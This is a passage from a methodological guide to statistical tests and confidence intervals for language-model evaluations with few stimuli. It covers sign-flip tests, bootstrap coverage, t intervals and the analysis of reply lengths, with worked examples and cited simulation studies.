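Listing all the patterns becomes slow as the number of stimuli grows. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* lists them all for up to 20 tasks and draws 100,000 random patterns for 36 tasks. If b of m random patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is

(b + 1)/(m + 1).

The added 1 counts the observed pattern. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, criticise the common use of b/m, which can give a p-value of zero. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each, about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if none had an effect, and no correction for multiple testing would remove them. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out the conditions under which the formula with the added 1 is exact, and notes that including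 the observed pattern among the random ones has the same effect as adding 1.

With six stimuli, a sign-flip test can list all 64 sign patterns, and drawing them at random only adds noise. The exact p-value in the running example is 0.0625, but with 100 random patterns, the estimate b/m (the share of patterns at least as extreme as the observed one) would be 0.05 or lower about 40% of the time. Using (b + 1)/(m + 1) instead reduces this to about 25%.

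Drawing sign patterns at random also introduces a second minimum p-value, which is easy to confuse with the first. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* draws 10,000 sign patterns per test, so its p-values cannot fall below about 0.0001. One of its datasets has 5,200 responses to only eight prompts. A paired comparison across eight prompts has an exact minimum p-value of 0.0078, however many patterns the researcher draws.

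### No effect on any stimulus, or no effect on average

"Pressure makes no difference" can mean that pressure has no effect on any unit (Fisher's sharp null) or only that its effects average to zero (the weak null). *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) explains why the weak null is harder to test. In the paper's setting, each unit receives one treatment, so its outcome under the other is unobserved. Under the sharp null, that outcome must equal the observed one, but the weak null does not determine it.

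*A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) defines the sharp null as every unit having the same outcome under both treatments. A language model's replies vary even when the prompt doesn't change, so here the sharp null means that each stimulus has the same distribution of replies under both wordings. The 40 neutral and 40 pressured replies to a stimulus are then exchangeable, so swapping their labels gives an equally likely data set. Swapping all the labels for one stimulus reverses the sign of its effect, so the sign-flip test is exact. This holds even for hand-picked stimuli, as long as both conditions have the same number of samples.

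Anything else that differs between the conditions can break exchangeability. If the neutral replies came before a model update and the pressured ones after it, the test might detect a difference caused by the update. Ezaki and colleagues fixed the order of their runs beforehand so that no type of description was tied to a particular period.

Under the weak null, pressure may strongly affect individual stimuli as long as the effects average to zero over the population. The sign-flip test is then exact if the effects are independent and their distribution is symmetric around zero, so that +20 is as common as −20, for example. Under the null that Zheng and colleagues define for their sign-flip tests, reversing any combination of signs leaves the joint distribution of the effects unchanged. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* states its null as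 a zero mean over a population of tasks and also assumes that the differences are symmetric, which a zero mean does not guarantee.

Skewed effects can give the sign-flip test a high false positive rate. Suppose pressure raises the target rate by 5 points for nine stimuli in ten and lowers it by 45 points for the tenth, so the mean effect is zero. A random set of six stimuli has a 0.9⁶ = 53% chance of including none of the rare kind. With enough samples to measure each effect accurately, all six would then be positive and the test would give p = 0.031. The test would therefore reject a true null about half the time at a nominal 5% level. More samples per stimulus would not help, but with 60 stimuli the false positive rate would fall to about 6%.

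Ritzwoller and colleagues show that as the number of observations grows, the error rate of the sign-flip test approaches its nominal level for any distribution with a zero mean and finite variance. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) reports that when the number of clusters is fixed, this kind of argument requires errors symmetric around zero. Six effects are too few to check for symmetry, so a researcher with six stimuli has to assume it.

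| Test | What it uses | When its p-value is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Direction of each effect | Positive and negative effects are equally likely |
| Signed-rank test | Direction and rank of each effect | Effects are symmetric around zero |
| Sign-flip test | Direction and size of each effect | Effects are symmetric around zero |
| Paired t-test | Mean and standard deviation of the effects | Effects are normally distributed with mean zero |
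| Mann-Whitney test, label permutation | Rates of two separate sets of stimuli | Both sets of rates come from the same distribution |

All five also require the stimuli to be independent. In the skewed example, the t-test would also reject wrongly, because six nearly equal effects have a tiny standard error. The sign test would often reject too, but correctly, because it tests whether pressure raises the rate for most stimuli, and here it does.

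Yes-or-no outcomes are an exception to the problem of skew. Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, prove that in a matched-pairs experiment with binary outcomes, the randomisation test and McNemar's test are also valid for the null of zero average effect. When stimuli are drawn at random from a population and each cell has one sample, each difference can only be −1, 0 or +1, so a mean of zero requires −1 and +1 to be equally likely. The running example uses averages over 40 samples, which can take many more values, so this protection does not apply to it.

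### Why shuffling individual samples tests only the fixed set

The researcher can test the sharp null with much more power by shuffling the labels among the 80 replies to each stimulus instead of swapping all 40 labels together. In the running example, random labels would put an average of 68.5 target answers in the pressured condition, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The actual number is 97, which is 6.6 standard deviations higher, and the p-value is well below one in a billion.

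The two tests can both be valid even though this p-value differs from 0.0625. Shuffling the samples gives very strong evidence that pressure affects replies to at least one of the six stimuli. But it only moves replies within a stimulus, and it takes no account of how much the effect varies between stimuli.

Ezaki and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 48 saved states from their simulations. They showed GPT-5.4 mini each state in all three descriptions, collected 32 replies to each, and shuffled the description labels within states. None of the 5,000 random shuffles gave a difference as large as the real one, so p = 1/5,001, or 0.0002. This p-value applies to those 48 states. They resampled whole states to get intervals meant to reflect variation between states.

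### Choosing the unit in practice

Zheng and colleagues averaged the repetitions of each of their 24 everyday decision tasks, so that all the repetitions of a task changed sign together. They then went through all 2²⁴ sign patterns, about 17 million. For Claude Opus 4.7 they had 23 tasks, because the provider's safety filter affected one.

Wang and colleagues also average the codings for each mathematical statement before flipping signs, and they list every sign pattern when there are 20 or fewer statements. Readers can check whether a reported result used the stated unit by comparing its p-value with the smallest one the test could produce. One of their tables marks an effect based on seven statements as significant at 0.001, but a two-sided sign-flip test on seven units cannot give a p-value below about 0.016. Three models rewrote each of these statements, so the test may have counted each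 model's version separately.

Choosing the wrong unit can make an otherwise exact test useless. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had models play shoppers who read a customer's message and said whether they would be interested in the product. Each message came in several paraphrases, and all the shoppers saw the same ones. Helm and Priebe compared two sets of paraphrases about the same sneakers, so any significant difference was a false positive. With 50 shoppers, five paraphrases per set and five replies to each, a sign test over shoppers found a significant difference in more than half the trials for seven of the ten models. The shoppers were not independent, because a paraphrase that appealed to one tended to appeal to others.

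Helm and Priebe instead average over the shoppers and flip signs over wordings, which reduced false positives to 7% or less. But with only five wordings, the p-value of an exact two-sided test cannot be lower than 0.0625, so the test should never reject at 5%. Their algorithm draws sign patterns at random and omits the added 1, so its p-values can fall below this minimum. They report that with five wordings the test detected a real difference between sneakers and boots up to 67% of the time, but that figure would be zero if the test counted every sign pattern.

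## Bootstrap and t intervals with few stimuli

An exact test gives a p-value but doesn't show how large the effect might be, so researchers usually report a confidence interval too. Miller notes that people who evaluate language models commonly measure uncertainty by bootstrapping, or resampling their data. For the six stimulus-level effects in the running example, the standard bootstrap interval runs from about 5 to 48 points and excludes zero, while the interval based on Student's t distribution runs from −8 to 56 and includes it.

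### Resampling six stimuli

The bootstrap treats the data as a stand-in for the population. In the basic version, as Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes it, the researcher does the following:

1. Draw n observations at random from the n in the data, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean of this resample.
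3. Repeat many times, for example 10,000.
4. Take the middle 95% of the resampled means as the interval.

The result is the percentile interval. The standard deviation of the resampled means is the bootstrap standard error.

The meaning of the interval depends on what the researcher draws in step 1. In the running example there are four obvious choices.

| What the researcher resamples | Standard error (points) | What it estimates |
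|---|---:|---|
| All responses in a condition, ignoring the stimulus | 4.0 | The same as the pooled analysis |
| Samples within each cell | 3.2 | Uncertainty about these six stimuli |
| Whole stimuli, each with all its samples | 11.3 | Uncertainty about new stimuli |
| Whole stimuli, then samples within each | 11.7 | The same, with sampling noise counted twice |

The third choice, the cluster bootstrap, keeps both conditions of a stimulus together, so the researcher resamples the six effects. The fourth choice counts sampling noise twice, because the observed effects already contain it and redrawing the replies adds more. This hardly matters with 40 samples per cell, but with five samples per cell and many stimuli, the standard error would be about 14% too large.

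Six draws from six stimuli have 6⁶ = 46,656 possible outcomes. The order doesn't affect the mean, so there are only 462 distinct resamples. A computer can list them all, which gives exact limits of 5.4 and 47.9 points. Drawing 10,000 resamples at random only approximates these limits, and drawing a million would add no information about the population.

Stimulus A accounts for most of the spread. About a third of the resamples leave it out, and their means average 12.5 points. For the other resamples, that average rises by 11.25 points with each copy of A they contain.

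### Why the percentile interval is too narrow

Like the clustered standard error, the bootstrap in effect divides the squared deviations by n, while the usual variance estimate s² divides by n − 1. The bootstrap standard error is therefore

√((n − 1)/n) × s/√n = 0.913 × 12.4 = 11.3 points.

The other problem is the multiplier. If the resampled means are roughly normal, the middle 95% of them extends about 1.96 bootstrap standard errors either side of the estimate. That would be enough if we knew the true standard deviation. But s is only an estimate, and with six effects it is often too small. Student's t distribution allows for this. With n − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.57, and the t interval is

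23.75 ± 2.57 × 12.4, or −8.1 to 55.6 points.

The two shortfalls multiply:

(1.96/2.57) × √(5/6) = 0.70.

The percentile interval should therefore be about 30% narrower than the t interval, but in the running example it is 33% narrower because the resampled means are not exactly normal.

The same calculation gives these results for other numbers of stimuli. The coverage figures assume normally distributed effects, for which the t interval has exactly 95% coverage.

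| Stimuli | Percentile interval narrower by about | Approximate coverage |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 47% | 81% |
| 6 | 30% | 87% |
| 8 | 22% | 89% |
| 12 | 15% | 91% |
| 30 | 6% | 94% |

In one of Hesterberg's examples, a student timed the commercials in ten half-hours of basic cable television. The percentile interval for the average commercial time per half-hour was 8.38 to 9.99 minutes. A t interval from the same ten numbers is 8.21 to 10.20, so the percentile interval is 19% narrower, close to the 18% predicted by the formula.

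Every resampled mean is an average of observed effects, so a percentile interval cannot extend beyond the smallest and largest of them. If all the effects are positive, the interval excludes zero, however few stimuli there are. Suppose pressure has no effect on average and the effects are symmetric around zero. Four effects all have the same sign 12.5% of the time, so the interval gives a false positive at least that often. With three stimuli, the false positive rate is at least 25%. With only one stimulus, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width.

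### Corrected bootstrap intervals

The simplest correction is to use more extreme percentiles. Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval uses percentiles that make the result match the t interval for normal data. With six stimuli, these are the 0.24th and 99.76th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. The SAS manual page *The TTEST Procedure* mentions corrections of this kind for what it calls narrowness bias, and warns that the bootstrap tends to perform poorly in small samples.

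The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval also changes the percentiles, but to correct for bias and skewness. It chooses them using the share of resampled means below the original estimate and a measure of how skewed the effects are. In the running example, it uses roughly the 6th and 99.4th percentiles, which moves the lower limit further from zero. The interval still does not correct for the small number of stimuli.

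The studentised bootstrap, or bootstrap-t, calculates a standard error for every resample. It subtracts the original estimate from each resampled mean, divides the result by that resample's standard error, and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios in place of ±2.57. In the running example these percentiles are −7.4 and 1.8. The first is far below zero because resamples without A often have a low mean and a very small standard error. The method multiplies each percentile by the original standard error and subtracts the result from the estimate, so the negative percentile raises the upper limit to 116 points, although a rate cannot rise by more than 100.

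The smooth bootstrap adds a little random noise to every effect it draws. If the noise has a standard deviation of s/√n, the variance of a drawn effect becomes

s²(n − 1)/n + s²/n = s²,

which corrects the standard error. With this amount of noise the multiplier is still about 1.96, so with six stimuli the interval remains too narrow.

| Method | Interval for the running example (points) |
|---|---:|
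| Percentile | 5 to 48 |
| Expanded percentile | 2 to 60 |
| BCa | 8 to 56 |
| Studentised | 2 to 116 |
| Smooth | about 2 to 50 |
| Student's t | −8 to 56 |

All five bootstrap intervals exclude zero, including the two that are nearly as wide as the t interval or wider, because they follow the skewness of the data. The observed effects have a long upper tail and a short lower one, so the bootstrap methods extend the interval upwards and keep the lower limit close to the estimate. That would be right if the population had the same shape, but the long upper tail comes mainly from one stimulus, and another set of six could easily be skewed the other way.

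### Intervals from sign flips

A researcher can also build an interval by inverting the sign-flip test. To check whether a mean effect of μ₀ fits the data, the researcher subtracts μ₀ from all six effects and runs the test on the remainders. The 95% interval contains every μ₀ that the test does not reject at the 5% level.

With six stimuli, the only p-value below 0.05 is 2/64, which requires all six remainders to have the same sign. This happens only if μ₀ lies below the smallest effect or above the largest. The interval is therefore the range of the data, from −2.5 to 80 points. If the population of effects is symmetric around its mean, the coverage is 1 − 2/64, or 96.9%.

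Slightly lower confidence levels give much narrower intervals. A 93.75% interval runs from 1.25 to 57.5 points, and a 90.6% interval from 3.75 to 47.5. The 90.6% interval is almost the same as the nominal 95% percentile bootstrap interval. With five stimuli, the test can never reject at the 5% level, so a 95% interval would be unbounded.

Econometricians use the wild cluster bootstrap when they have few clusters. It keeps every cluster in the data and multiplies each cluster's residuals by +1 or −1 at random. A residual is the difference between an observation and its expected value under the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is a mean effect of zero, the residuals are the six effects themselves, so the method goes through the same 64 sign patterns and gives the same p-value of 0.0625. Inverting the test also gives the same interval. Some versions use more than two multipliers, which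 produces more distinct p-values, but those p-values are still computed from six effects.

### Simulated evaluations

The calculations above apply to averages over many samples. Small sets cause a further problem when each question has a single right-or-wrong answer, and Bowyer and colleagues examined it by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracy rates uniformly between 0 and 1, then generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For all 80,000 data sets, they calculated several kinds of interval and checked how often each kind contained the true rate.

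Normal-approximation intervals and percentile bootstrap intervals both contained the true value less often than intended. Even with 100 questions, a nominal 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian Beta interval came close to the intended coverage at every sample size.

In the smallest sets, the intervals often miss the true rate because they have no width, which happens with both methods when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. If all true rates are equally likely, this happens half the time with three questions, so neither method's intervals can contain the true rate more than about 50% of the time. With ten questions, it happens 18% of the time.

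A second simulation is closer to a small stimulus set, because the questions came in groups and the true rate varied between groups. Only a Bayesian model that included this variation gave the right coverage at every data set size. Clustered standard errors gave the wrong coverage in small data sets. In a third simulation, two models answered the same questions, and when there were few questions, all the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference between the models contained the true difference far too rarely.

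The Bayesian methods had an advantage in these comparisons because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same distributions that the methods assumed. This guarantees good average coverage as long as the rest of the model is right. When they drew the true rates from other distributions, Bayesian coverage got worse in some cases but generally did not fall below that of the normal intervals. With only six groups, the assumption about how much groups differ could still strongly influence the result.

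The Wilson interval does not solve the problem in the running example either, because the six effects are differences between averages over 40 samples. The interval applies only to a count of yes-or-no outcomes, such as the number of stimuli whose majority answer changed.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested a wider range of outcomes and methods for evalstats, a free statistics package for AI evaluation. The simulations used invented data with many distributions, some of them deliberately awkward, and small random subsets of real benchmark results. For paired differences on a continuous scale, the closest match to the running example, 95% intervals had the following average coverage on the invented data.

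| Interval | 15 items | 100 items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Percentile bootstrap | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| BCa | 91.1% | 94.5% |
| Studentised bootstrap | 94.2% | 94.9% |
| Smooth bootstrap | 95.3% | 96.2% |
| Student's t | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Logit-t | 95.1% | 95.0% |

The percentile result at 15 items is very close to the 92% that the calculation for normal effects predicts. In the worst single combination of distribution and sample size, though, coverage fell below the average, to 86.7% for the t interval and 78.7% for the BCa interval.

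Coverage was much worse for paired yes-or-no outcomes. The percentile interval contained the true value 62.9% of the time with 15 items and 88.6% with 100, and no bootstrap method reached 95% even with 100. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The smooth bootstrap kept its nominal coverage on continuous scores and ratings, but Arawjo considers it a poor rule of thumb because its intervals become too wide as the amount of data grows.

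The package chooses these intervals instead:

| Outcome | One condition | Difference between paired conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Wilson | Bonett-Price |
| Continuous, with fixed limits | Logit-t | Logit-t |
| Rating scale | Logit-t | Bayesian interval based on a normal model |

The logit-t interval is a t interval calculated on the log-odds scale, which keeps it within the possible range of scores. The Bonett-Price interval adds one to the number of pairs that changed in each direction before applying a normal-approximation formula, so its width is above zero even if no pair changed.

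More reliable intervals can make a small experiment look much less informative. Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting customer support messages, repeatedly drawing 20 messages from a set of 120 and treating the results on all 120 as the truth. For the difference between two prompts, a percentile bootstrap interval contained the true value in 88% of draws and a BCa bootstrap interval in 82%. Even after a correction for multiple comparisons, at least one of the bootstrap intervals for the 28 pairs of prompts missed its true value in about 90% of draws. With the package's own intervals, this happened in only 0.6% of draws. But those intervals could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws of 20 messages, compared with 97% of draws of 80.

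evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would not analyse the running example. Arawjo describes the cutoff as only loosely based on the simulations. The t interval has exact coverage for two or more normally distributed effects, so the cutoff is not a mathematical limit. But the simulations of paired intervals start at 15 items, so they offer no direct evidence about how these methods perform with six.

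### When the interval and the test disagree

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, report a case where the bootstrap and the sign-flip test lead to different conclusions. They studied AI agents that work on a computer's command line. When their software detected a situation that had led to failures in earlier runs, it gave the agent a short, specific instruction. In the control condition, it gave a generic reminder at the same points, telling the agent to review its work. The agents attempted each of 14 tasks twice in each condition.

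Agents with the specific instructions succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts, compared with 10 of 28 for the control, a difference of 25 percentage points. Agarwal and Jain averaged the two attempts at each task and used the task as the unit of analysis. Resampling tasks gave a 95% interval of 7.1 to 46.4 points, which excludes zero, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.061. They attribute the conflict to the small, discrete sample and to the two methods being used to answer different questions. They report both results and call the effect large but not settled.

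The figures are consistent with five tasks improving, two by 100 points and three by 50, while the other nine did not change. Resampling such data gives a lower limit of exactly 7.1 points. No effect is negative, so a resampled mean can reach zero only if all 14 draws land on unchanged tasks, which happens about 0.2% of the time. The sign-flip test depends only on the five non-zero effects, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. Agarwal and Jain used random sign patterns, which could easily have given 0.061.

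A t interval would not have resolved the conflict, because for this pattern it runs from about 3 to 47 points and also excludes zero. The normal approximation is doubtful here because most of the effects are exactly zero. The sign-flip test relies on symmetry instead, but it has very little power with five non-zero effects. Agarwal and Jain's cautious wording seems right.

They also tested a single instruction, about keeping a server running, on seven tasks with two other models. Success rose from 7 to 19 of 21 attempts for one model and from 11 to 19 for the other. Five tasks improved for the first model and four for the second, and none got worse, so the exact p-values were 0.063 and 0.125. A percentile interval would have excluded zero for both models.

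### What the t interval assumes

The t interval corrects for the small number of stimuli, but its coverage is exact only for normal effects. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, gives formulas for what happens otherwise. Let γ be the skewness of the population of effects and κ its excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution. For a 95% interval, the difference between actual and intended coverage is approximately

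(0.11/n) × (0.14κ − 2.16γ² − 3.42)

if the researcher uses 1.96 and divides by n when estimating the variance, and

(0.11/n) × (0.14κ − 2.16γ²)

with Student's t. The t interval removes the constant −3.42, which represents the two shortfalls derived above, but leaves the loss from skewness unchanged.

The six effects have a skewness of about 1.2 and almost no excess kurtosis. If the population had the same shape, the t interval's coverage would be about 89% by the second formula. This estimate is rough because the formula is an approximation for large n, and six effects are too few to estimate a population's skewness well.

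Extreme skewness causes a much larger failure. In the earlier example where one stimulus in ten has a large opposite effect, the t interval contains the true mean of zero only about 47% of the time, because more than half of random sets of six stimuli include none of the rare kind. The percentile bootstrap does no better, because no calculation on six similar effects can reveal that one stimulus in ten behaves differently.

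Hesterberg criticises t intervals for this reason. The usual rule that 30 observations are enough is far too optimistic for skewed data, and Hesterberg suggests thinking in terms of 5,000. This is an argument for better bootstrap methods in large samples. In the journal version, Hesterberg (2015) concludes that percentile intervals are less accurate than t intervals for small samples but more accurate for larger ones.

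*Quantifying Uncertainty* (2024) defends the bootstrap more strongly, based on a review of earlier comparisons with classical methods. Apart from one early study, it finds only three cases in which a classical interval beat the best bootstrap variant, and one of those involved samples of 13 and 15. But a researcher with one data set does not know which variant will be best, and in the running example the variants' upper limits range from 48 to 116 points. In a 2023 study of numerical integration, the plain t interval had more accurate coverage than two bootstrap intervals, which prompted Owen to derive the formulas.

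Miller objects more mildly to the bootstrap, considering it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated, because the ordinary standard error already works for a mean over many questions. With six stimuli, Miller's usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small. It gives an interval of −0.5 to 48 points, and for normal effects such intervals would cover the true mean about 89% of the time rather than 95%. The mean of six paired effects is a simple estimate, so a t interval is the better default. Printing the six effects beside it lets readers see how much the result depends on A.

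## Comparing response lengths

Unlike rates, which lie between 0 and 1, response lengths have almost no upper limit, so a few very long replies can dominate an average. The researcher therefore has to decide which summary statistic of the lengths to compare. Each stimulus then gives one effect, and the same tests and intervals for six effects apply as before.

### The shape of length data

*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) sampled 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Reply lengths for most prompts had a long right tail. On average, the 90th percentile of length was 4.6 times the median, and the longest tenth of replies accounted for 36% of the total length. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of length is normally distributed, fitted the lengths acceptably for 60% of prompts, and a similar curve with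 heavier tails did so for 93%. Taking logarithms therefore removes much of the skew but leaves some extreme values.

*Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found less spread among 16 replies per prompt from two small models. Replies typically differed from their prompt's median length by 11% to 18%, but for six example prompts the longest reply was about two to four times the median.

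Reply length can vary much more between prompts than between runs of the same prompt. In *PromptResponse* (2026), which covers ten runs of each coding prompt, the standard deviation of reply length was 28 to 44 characters within a prompt, depending on the prompt's format, and over 150 across all prompts. Differences between prompts therefore accounted for roughly 90% or more of the variance, which makes paired comparisons especially useful for length.

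Refusals can add a second peak to the distribution of response lengths. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) separated 998 refusals, of 6 to 95 words, from other replies before examining length. If full answers have 200 words and refusals have 20, and pressure raises the refusal rate from 10% to 30%, the mean length falls by 20%. The geometric mean (the average on the log scale, converted back to words) falls by 37%, because logarithms give very short replies a lot of weight. The median stays at 200 words. No full answer became shorter, so readers need the refusal rate as well as the change in length.

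### Four estimands that can disagree

There are four common ways to define the effect of pressure on length for one stimulus. Suppose every neutral reply has 100 words. Under pressure, nine replies in ten have 80 words and the tenth has 600.

| Estimand | Effect of pressure |
|---|---:|
| Difference in means | +32 words |
| Ratio of geometric means | 0.98 (a 2% decrease) |
| Difference in medians | −20 words |
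| Probability that a pressured reply is longer than a neutral one | 10% |

All four measures describe the same replies correctly. Someone who pays by the token needs the means, because the total cost is the mean length times the number of replies. The medians describe what a typical user sees. The ratio of geometric means suits effects that grow with the length of the reply, such as an extra caveat in every paragraph. The last measure doesn't reflect how much longer a reply is, so the 600-word reply counts the same as a 101-word reply.

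If pressure lengthens every reply by the same percentage, the four measures agree on the direction of the change. They can disagree if pressure changes the shape of the distribution. For log-normal lengths with a median of 100 words, raising the standard deviation of the logarithms from 0.5 to 1 increases the mean from 113 to 165 words but leaves the median and geometric mean at 100.

A less obvious problem is that medians are biased in small samples of skewed data. Rousselet and Wilcox (2020), in *Reaction Times and other Skewed Distributions*, simulated reaction times with a true median of 509 milliseconds. Medians of 10 samples were on average about 15 milliseconds too high, and medians of 100 samples were less than 1 millisecond too high. This bias largely cancels when both conditions have the same number of samples. But with 200 participants and very skewed data, comparing 10 or 20 trials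 in one condition with 200 in the other gave false positives more than half the time. A bootstrap correction removed most of the bias. The problem hardly arises with 40 samples in every cell, but it can return if the researcher discards replies from one condition.

### The six stimuli again

Suppose the replies in the running example had the following geometric mean lengths.

| Stimulus | Neutral (words) | Pressured (words) | Difference (words) | Increase | Log ratio |
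|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 120 | 180 | 60 | 50% | 0.405 |
| B | 200 | 260 | 60 | 30% | 0.262 |
| C | 90 | 108 | 18 | 20% | 0.182 |
| D | 150 | 165 | 15 | 10% | 0.095 |
| E | 300 | 315 | 15 | 5% | 0.049 |
| F | 80 | 112 | 32 | 40% | 0.336 |

To get a log ratio, the researcher averages the logarithms of the 40 lengths in each cell and subtracts the neutral average from the pressured one. The mean of the six log ratios is 0.222, which corresponds to a 25% increase in length (e^0.222 = 1.25). Their standard deviation is 0.139, so the standard error is 0.139/√6 = 0.057. The t interval runs from 0.076 to 0.367 on the log scale, or an increase of 8% to 44%. All six effects are positive, so the exact sign-flip p-value is 0.031, the lowest possible with six stimuli.

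B gains nearly twice as many words as F, but F has the larger percentage increase. The average gain is 33 words, with a t interval of 11 to 56. Dividing the mean length of the six replies in one condition by the mean in the other gives 190/157, an increase of 21%. This is lower than 25% because E, which barely changes, has the longest replies and so gets more weight. Averaging the log ratios gives every stimulus equal weight.

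The Hodges-Lehmann estimate is less sensitive to extreme stimuli. It is the median of the averages of all 21 pairs of log ratios, including each ratio paired with itself. Here it is also 25%. If A's pressured replies had a geometric mean of 600 words instead of 180, the mean log ratio would imply a 53% increase, with a t interval from −18% to 184%, but the Hodges-Lehmann estimate would still be 25%. That stability is useful if A's replies were long because the model got stuck repeating itself, but it hides the most important result if pressure does make some replies five times as long.

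Inverting the signed-rank test gives the matching 95% interval, which is again the range of the data, here 5% to 50%. There is little evidence on how well small-sample intervals work for lengths, because Arawjo mainly studied yes-or-no outcomes, ratings and scores with fixed limits.

### Replies cut off by a token limit

Most experiments cap the number of tokens in a reply. Statisticians call a reply that hits the cap a censored observation, because the researcher knows only that it would have been at least that long. The same cap can affect models differently. In *LatentMD* (2026), a cap of 7,168 tokens cut off 12% to 13% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash and none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

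Cut-off replies can also be concentrated in a few models or languages when the overall rate is low. In *PowerBench* (2026), 0.44% of replies reached the limit, but two models produced 843 of the 989 cut-off replies in Swahili, and the researchers left both models out of their language comparisons. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) compares the lengths of English and Norwegian replies. The researchers did not record why each reply ended, so they later searched for replies without final punctuation. They found about 110, roughly 70% of them in Norwegian, probably because Norwegian text uses more tokens per word.

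Dropping cut-off replies can distort a length comparison more than keeping them. Suppose reply lengths for stimulus B are log-normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, and a 400-word limit cuts off 8% of neutral replies and 19% of pressured ones. The true 30% increase would then appear as follows.

| Treatment of cut-off replies | Measured increase |
|---|---:|
| Drop them and compare geometric means | 19% |
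| Count them as 400 words and compare geometric means | 26% |
| Count them as 400 words and compare medians | 30% |

The median works here because the limit affects fewer than half of the replies in each condition. Raising the limit would be simpler, but it doesn't always help. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled a limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and about as many replies still exceeded it.

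Token limits can also change a model's answers. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small models multiple-choice questions and then challenged each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With at most 96 tokens to respond, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. The higher limit still cut off 6% of its replies, and it abandoned 39% of its right answers in those replies, compared with 12% in complete ones. Excluding cut-off replies would therefore lower the measured rate of abandoning right answers as well as the average reply length.

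### Comparing whole distributions

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks for any difference between the two distributions of reply length, not just a difference in averages. Its statistic is the largest vertical gap between their cumulative curves, which show the share of replies no longer than each length. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random pressured reply is longer than a random neutral one, minus the probability that it is shorter. It runs from −1 to 1 and is a rescaled form of the Mann-Whitney statistic.

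Both methods give misleading results if the researcher pools the replies to all six stimuli. Suppose pressure has no effect on five stimuli but makes the model refuse the sixth, E, in a single line every time. Suppose also that E's neutral replies are always the longest. E supplies a sixth of the replies, so the pooled curves differ by about 17 percentage points. With 240 replies per condition, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives p = 0.003 and the Mann-Whitney test gives about 7 in a billion, although pressure changed the replies to only one stimulus.

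Neuroscientists call this error pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* discusses an analysis that treated well over 100 measurements as independent, although they probably came from far fewer mice. Ruszczycki, Szepesi and colleagues (2012), in *Sampling issues in quantitative analysis of dendritic spines morphology*, simulated the problem with measurements of tiny protrusions on nerve cells. They compared two control groups of four animals, scaling each animal's measurements by its own random factor. False positives from the pooled Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rose rapidly once the standard deviation of that factor passed a threshold between 5% and 15%. The threshold was lower when each animal supplied more measurements.

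Pooling can also understate the size of an effect. If the lengths in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale within each cell, Cliff's delta ranges from 0.05 for E to 0.43 for A, with an average of 0.24. Pooling all the replies gives 0.19, because many of the comparisons are between a reply to a short question and a reply to a long one. The pooled Mann-Whitney p-value would be about 0.0003, while a sign-flip test on the six deltas gives 0.031.

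It is better to calculate the statistic within each stimulus first and then analyse the six results. *A robust and representative lower bound on object processing speed in humans* does the first step with participants, computing Cliff's delta separately for each one. The Hodges-Lehmann estimate can also be calculated within a stimulus, as the median of all 1,600 differences between a pressured and a neutral reply to that stimulus.

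Cliff's delta depends on the spread of the replies as well as on the shift between conditions. Halving the spread would raise A's delta from 0.43 to 0.75 with the same 50% increase in length. Delta is also a poor measure of the size of the shift once the distributions barely overlap. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), one model averages about 30 tokens per reply and another 1,284. Their length distributions overlap by 2.2%, so delta would be close to its maximum and would change little if the gap were half as large.

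The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic has no sign, so a sign-flip test cannot use it directly. Like a flip rate, it also has a resampling floor, which averages a little under 0.2 for two sets of 40 replies to the same prompt. One solution is to split the neutral replies to each stimulus into two random halves of 20. The researcher computes the statistic between the two halves, then between the first half and 20 pressured replies. If pressure has no effect, either value is equally likely to be the larger. Subtracting the first value from the second gives one signed effect per stimulus.

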